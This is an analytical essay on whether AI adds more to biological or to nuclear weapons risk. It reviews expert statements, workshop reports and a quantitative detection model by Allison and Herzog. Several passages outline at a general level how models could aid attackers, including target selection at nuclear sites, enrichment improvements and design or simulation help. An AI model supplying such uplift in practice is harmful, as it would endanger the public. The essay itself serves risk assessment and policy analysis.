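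Few groups have tried to build biological weapons, which is a good reason to lower estimates of biological risk. But few have tried to build nuclear weapons either, so lack of intent would change the ranking only if people were much less willing to use biological weapons than nuclear ones. A nuclear programme also needs a large organisation to stay committed for years, whereas a contagious pathogen might need only a small, skilled group.

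Capability can also affect intent. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, from July 2025, warns that AI could weaken defences against disease and so make biological weapons look more useful to those considering them. A group may show no interest today because it expects to fail. The statement's signatories, who include Bengio, the geneticist George Church and an Anthropic employee, also say that AI could lower barriers for malicious actors and make more dangerous pathogens possible, perhaps within a few years. Their worst case, which involves a sophisticated actor, could be as bad as COVID-19 or much worse. NTI lists the signatories' affiliations for identification only, so the statement does not commit their employers. It also does not compare biological weapons with nuclear ones.

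Some people who take biological risk seriously support the complaint about crowding out. Cassidy Nelson signed the NTI statement, and seven months later wrote with Rebecca Hersman that safety work had become too focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They want separate tests for chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread between people, and more attention to states and terrorist groups. Their examples are better evidence of neglect for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones. Shaw and colleagues are concerned about a "bomb in a cave" in synthetic biology, but they also think most nuclear and biological risks from AI lie between that scenario and speculation about human extinction.

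### Likelihood, harm and uplift

People who call biology the greater AI risk may mean that a biological attack is more likely, that it would do more harm, or that AI adds more to an attacker's chances. Bajema and Zarka mainly compare how much AI helps an attacker, while NTI's signatories discuss both that help and the harm an attack could do. Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, writes in a policy brief that AI-aided biological weapons could do at least as much damage as a general nuclear exchange. But a new proliferator with one crude bomb could not start such an exchange alone, so this is the wrong comparison for judging whether AI should worry us more in biology than in nuclear weapons.

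Invented numbers show how the three meanings can lead to different rankings. The last column is the rise in the chance of an attack multiplied by the deaths the attack would cause.

| Invented case | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths AI adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | 1% | 1.1% | 100,000 | 100 |
| Biological attack, not contagious | 0.1% | 0.4% | 10,000 | 30 |
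| Biological attack, contagious | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

The nuclear attack is the most likely of the three, with or without AI, but AI adds more to the probability of either biological attack. In expected deaths added by AI, an attack with a contagious pathogen ranks far above the nuclear attack, which ranks above an attack with a non-contagious pathogen. The case for ranking biology first on expected harm therefore depends heavily on pandemics.

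The principles that came out of the Asilomar meeting do not rank the two risks. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) describe both nuclear and biological weapons as extinction risks that existed before AI, and ask developers to check whether new models could help with either before releasing them.

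## Where the analysts concede that AI adds nuclear risk

Analysts who rank AI's biological risks above its nuclear risks still accept that AI adds some nuclear risk, and some of their concessions weaken the materials argument more than others. The argument never covered radiological devices, so conceding a risk there barely weakens it. Conceding that AI could help someone steal fissile material, or help a state that can already make it, weakens the argument more. The most serious concession is that AI might make fissile material easier to produce.

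### Radiological devices

A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It can use radioactive sources found in hospitals and industry, so it avoids the main barrier to a nuclear weapon, which is getting fissile material.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon guesses, in a single sentence, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might start to spread access to "nuclear, or at least radiological, capabilities". Fearon uses AGI loosely, for anything from today's models to systems far beyond human ability, and worries more about individuals and small groups getting such weapons than about states. Fearon makes this concession despite doubting most dramatic claims about AI and nuclear weapons, including the idea that AGI would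 let one country safely disarm another.

Little other work addresses the gap. Lackner and Kara (2025) accept in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that AI could also help people defeat security at sites holding highly radioactive sources, but they left those sites out to keep their project focused.

A dirty bomb would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear weapon. It also requires much less expertise, which leaves less for AI to add. Someone can accept all this and still say that AI adds little to the risk of nuclear weapons, but extending that claim to "nuclear and radiological" risk requires a separate argument about radiological risk.

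### Weak points in the protection of material and facilities

Lackner and Kara start from the point that if fissile material is the bottleneck, anything that helps a thief reach it matters a great deal. Like Bunn and the National Academies, they think a group with the material might manage to build a crude device, so they call the security of nuclear materials and facilities the most urgent concern. They also consider sabotage of a nuclear plant to release radiation, which requires no weapon.

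Their paper came out of meetings in July and October 2025 between nuclear security specialists and AI developers. The participants worried most that a model could draw useful conclusions from more public information than any person could read. They expected AI to help mainly with choosing a target and planning an attack, and less with carrying it out, because someone would probably still have to get inside the highest-risk sites. Some doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also sift through data.

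The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), which draws on the same workshops, calls AI a possible "accelerant" to existing threats and does not expect it to create entirely new ones. It considers nuclear sites better protected than biology or cybersecurity because they have physical barriers and long-established, layered security. It adds that the civil nuclear industry's openness with the public was less risky when people had to request documents and read them one by one.

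These two reports are not independent, because the Forum, whose members build the models, funded the workshops. Both reports put much of the burden of responding on the nuclear industry. That conclusion suits AI companies, but Lackner and Kara give a good reason for it. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model that is free to download, so a nuclear site has to assume that an attacker may have a capable model. The workshops collected expert opinion and did not measure how much any model helps.

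Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for NTI's study *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. Several feared that adversaries could use AI and commercial data to identify and manipulate the people responsible for nuclear weapons. The study concentrates on the arsenals of nuclear-armed states, so it is only indirect evidence about theft from civil sites. In *Arms Control Today*, Shaw and colleagues also accept that AI might help non-state groups find vulnerabilities in civil nuclear facilities, but they cite Lackner and Kara for this, so their statement adds little new evidence.

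This concession makes the argument less reassuring about terrorist groups. However, operators can review what they publish, and Lackner and Kara expect the same models to suggest ways to improve security.

### Help for technically advanced states

In February 2024 Stewart listed five ways a language model might help someone make weapons or the materials for them:

- outlining a production process;
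- helping to solve technical problems;
- writing code for simulations;
- designing parts;
- sending designs to a manufacturing service.

Stewart expected simulation code to be among the most useful kinds of AI help. The framework did not compare states with novices, but the help it listed would be more useful to states, because someone without a plant has no faults to diagnose and no process to simulate. The framework covered models sold to the public, and Stewart noted that governments might train specialised ones of their own.

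Stewart warned that some of AI's limits might soon disappear, including factual errors, a lack of specialised data and training not aimed at engineering. Calculation errors, at least, have since become much rarer, as the *TheoPhysEval* results show. Specialised nuclear data is still hard for outsiders to get, but a government with a nuclear industry can supply its own.

Shaw and colleagues' warning about technically advanced proliferators concerns weaponisation, a later stage. Besides fissile material, they list precision manufacturing, testing, delivery systems, and command and control as constraints. They add that purpose-built AI might help states that already have nuclear weapons design more sophisticated ones. Like Stewart, they warn that the present limits of AI models may be misleading.

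A state that can already make fissile material could probably build a weapon without AI. AI is more likely to help it build one faster, which would give inspectors and diplomats less time to react.

Having to organise people and production would still slow such a state down. Fearon points out that a brilliant idea for a weapon has to go through factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions, often made by people who want different things.

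### Help with producing the material

Jingjie He and Nikita Degtyarev argue in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2023) that AI could improve the production of nuclear material itself. Civil industries already use AI to make complex processes cheaper, safer and more efficient, and they think a nuclear programme could adapt some of these tools. They consider enrichment and reprocessing the most sensitive stages.

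The article supports a more modest claim than the "revolutionizing" in its subtitle. He and Degtyarev say that the gains depend on access to data from the equipment, which a newcomer lacks. They saw the most potential in AI that discovers new methods, but described its use in nuclear science as at an early stage, with few applications ready to adopt. That assessment is now three years old, and AI has since made scientific discoveries in other fields. Even so, their evidence is mostly about improving existing plants.

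These analysts consider AI algorithms impossible to control because the code is open and available worldwide. They therefore want governments to control sensitive production data and advanced computing equipment through national export controls and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which supplier states agree on common rules for nuclear exports. They also want nonproliferation bodies to hire people who understand AI and take advice from the industry.

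Several interviewees in Shaw and colleagues' NTI study had serious concerns that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make secret uranium enrichment easier, partly by making tacit knowledge more accessible. They also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. The study does not report how many interviewees held each view, and Shaw and colleagues say that it does not represent a consensus.

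### Whether enrichment was already within reach

Kemp's older argument suggests that the technical barrier is weak even without AI. For the 2014 study discussed earlier, Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Kemp told MIT News that the barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing surpassed what had once been the state of the art. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and many, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Kemp also considers secret centrifuge programmes extremely hard to detect and wants policy to focus on why states seek weapons.

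Kemp does think that running a research and development programme is still hard. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have struggled because of their political and bureaucratic institutions. AI would therefore make an achievable task somewhat easier for most industrial states, but its value to badly organised states would depend on whether better technical advice can make up for poor management.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, divides the spread of a technology into four stages: a state gets access to it, puts it to use, fits it into existing systems, and then faces other states' countermeasures. Montgomery argues that obstacles at each stage tend to keep the technology's overall effect small.

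Montgomery's main example is A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans Khan had stolen from a European company were incomplete and came without the designers' tacit knowledge. Montgomery cites Kemp's own estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while programmes that developed simpler machines at home took two on average. Iran and Libya then struggled with the same technology, and the network's shipments gave Western intelligence agencies a trail to follow. North Korea did better, but its first nuclear test used plutonium, so Montgomery concludes that Khan's help did not bring that test forward.

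Allison and Herzog reply that AI, unlike the hardware in such cases, is a general-purpose commercial technology, so most states will already have people who use it well. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. They could add that a model, unlike Khan's plans, can explain why a designer might have made a particular choice. Montgomery's points about motivation and poor government still hold, because neither problem comes from a lack of explanations.

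### The Allison and Herzog model

Allison and Herzog also try to quantify the problem. Their model scores proliferators on how well they can evade detection and the international community on how well it can detect them. Proliferators start at 20 and detectors at 50. Subtracting the detectors' score from the proliferators' score gives a starting gap of −30, and a negative gap favours the detectors.

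The proliferators' score grows quickly at first and then levels off towards a ceiling of 120. In the slowest case, it initially doubles every 36 months, roughly as fast as technologies such as 3D printing have spread, and AI levels off at about the standard of a capable graduate student. In the middle case, it doubles every 25 months, the time between the releases of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. In the fastest case, it doubles every 7 months, as some AI capabilities did in 2025. The detectors' score rises in jumps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7, because governments tend to improve monitoring after a crisis.

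The gap determines the chance of detecting a secret weapons programme:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The chance of detecting a secret attempt is about 98% when detectors lead by 10 units, 55% when the two sides are level and 12% when proliferators lead by 10, so it falls sharply around the point where proliferators overtake. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. Once proliferators are well ahead, 90% of attempts escape detection, which is 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.045 a year. In the slowest case, proliferators overtake after about 6.3 years. Over the remaining 3.7 years of the decade, that rate gives 3.7 × 0.045, or about 0.17 undetected attempts.

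Allison and Herzog then try much larger investments in detection, worth 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. They also run versions in which states respond to opportunity by making up to four times as many attempts once proliferators are far ahead. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

| Proliferators' score doubles every | Ordinary detection | Large investments | Ordinary detection, states respond to opportunity | Large investments, states respond to opportunity |
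|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog convert the expected number of undetected attempts, R, into the probability of at least one using P = 1 − e^(−R). In the fastest basic case, R is 0.40, which gives a probability of about one in three over the decade. Large investments in detection work well in the slowest case and hardly at all in the fastest, unless states respond to opportunity. They conclude that very rapid progress would call for controls on the technology itself and efforts to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons.

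### How much the model shows

Allison and Herzog say the model is not a predictive tool, and its inputs are judgements. They assume that each of about ten technologically advanced states has a 0.5% annual chance of starting a secret programme, which gives 0.05 attempts a year. The model therefore concerns capable states and is not evidence of a risk from novices using chatbots. As a check, they count the secret programmes uncovered since 1991, excluding two that began earlier, and get a rate of 0.06 a year, though this count omits any programmes that were never discovered.

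The assumed attempt rate and the 10% minimum chance of detection cap the basic result at 0.45 over ten years, however good AI becomes. The fastest case, at 0.40, is close to that cap. If states respond to opportunity, the cap rises to 1.8, so the figure of 1.44 comes largely from an assumption about how governments would behave. AI's share is also smaller than the totals. The slowest case reaches 0.17 even though AI levels off, and faster progress adds 0.09 or 0.23 to that.

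Equation 2 in the article has the wrong sign, which would make detection more likely as proliferators pulled ahead. The formula above is equation 5, which agrees with the text and reproduces the published results. By equation 5, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would reduce the risk in the fastest cases by only about 6%, because the share of attempts that escape detection falls from 90% to 85%. The article mistakenly says this change would halve the risk.

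A bigger weakness is that the model counts every undetected attempt as a success. A secret programme can evade inspectors and still fail, as Kemp's account of badly run programmes suggests. The fastest case also applies the growth rate of AI software to a state's whole ability to run a hidden programme, including its buildings, machines and staff. Allison and Herzog offer no evidence that this ability grows as fast as the software.

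Allison and Herzog cap the proliferators' score at 120 to represent limits on material and production, which they expect to hold even if designers have superintelligent AI. They tested ceilings from 100 to 140, all above the score of 82 that detectors reach after the large investments, so proliferators always end up ahead in the fastest case. With a ceiling of 70, the same equations give about 0.04 undetected attempts in the fastest case with large investments, instead of 0.39. Allison and Herzog therefore agree with Bajema and Zarka that material limits hold proliferators back, but disagree about how much.
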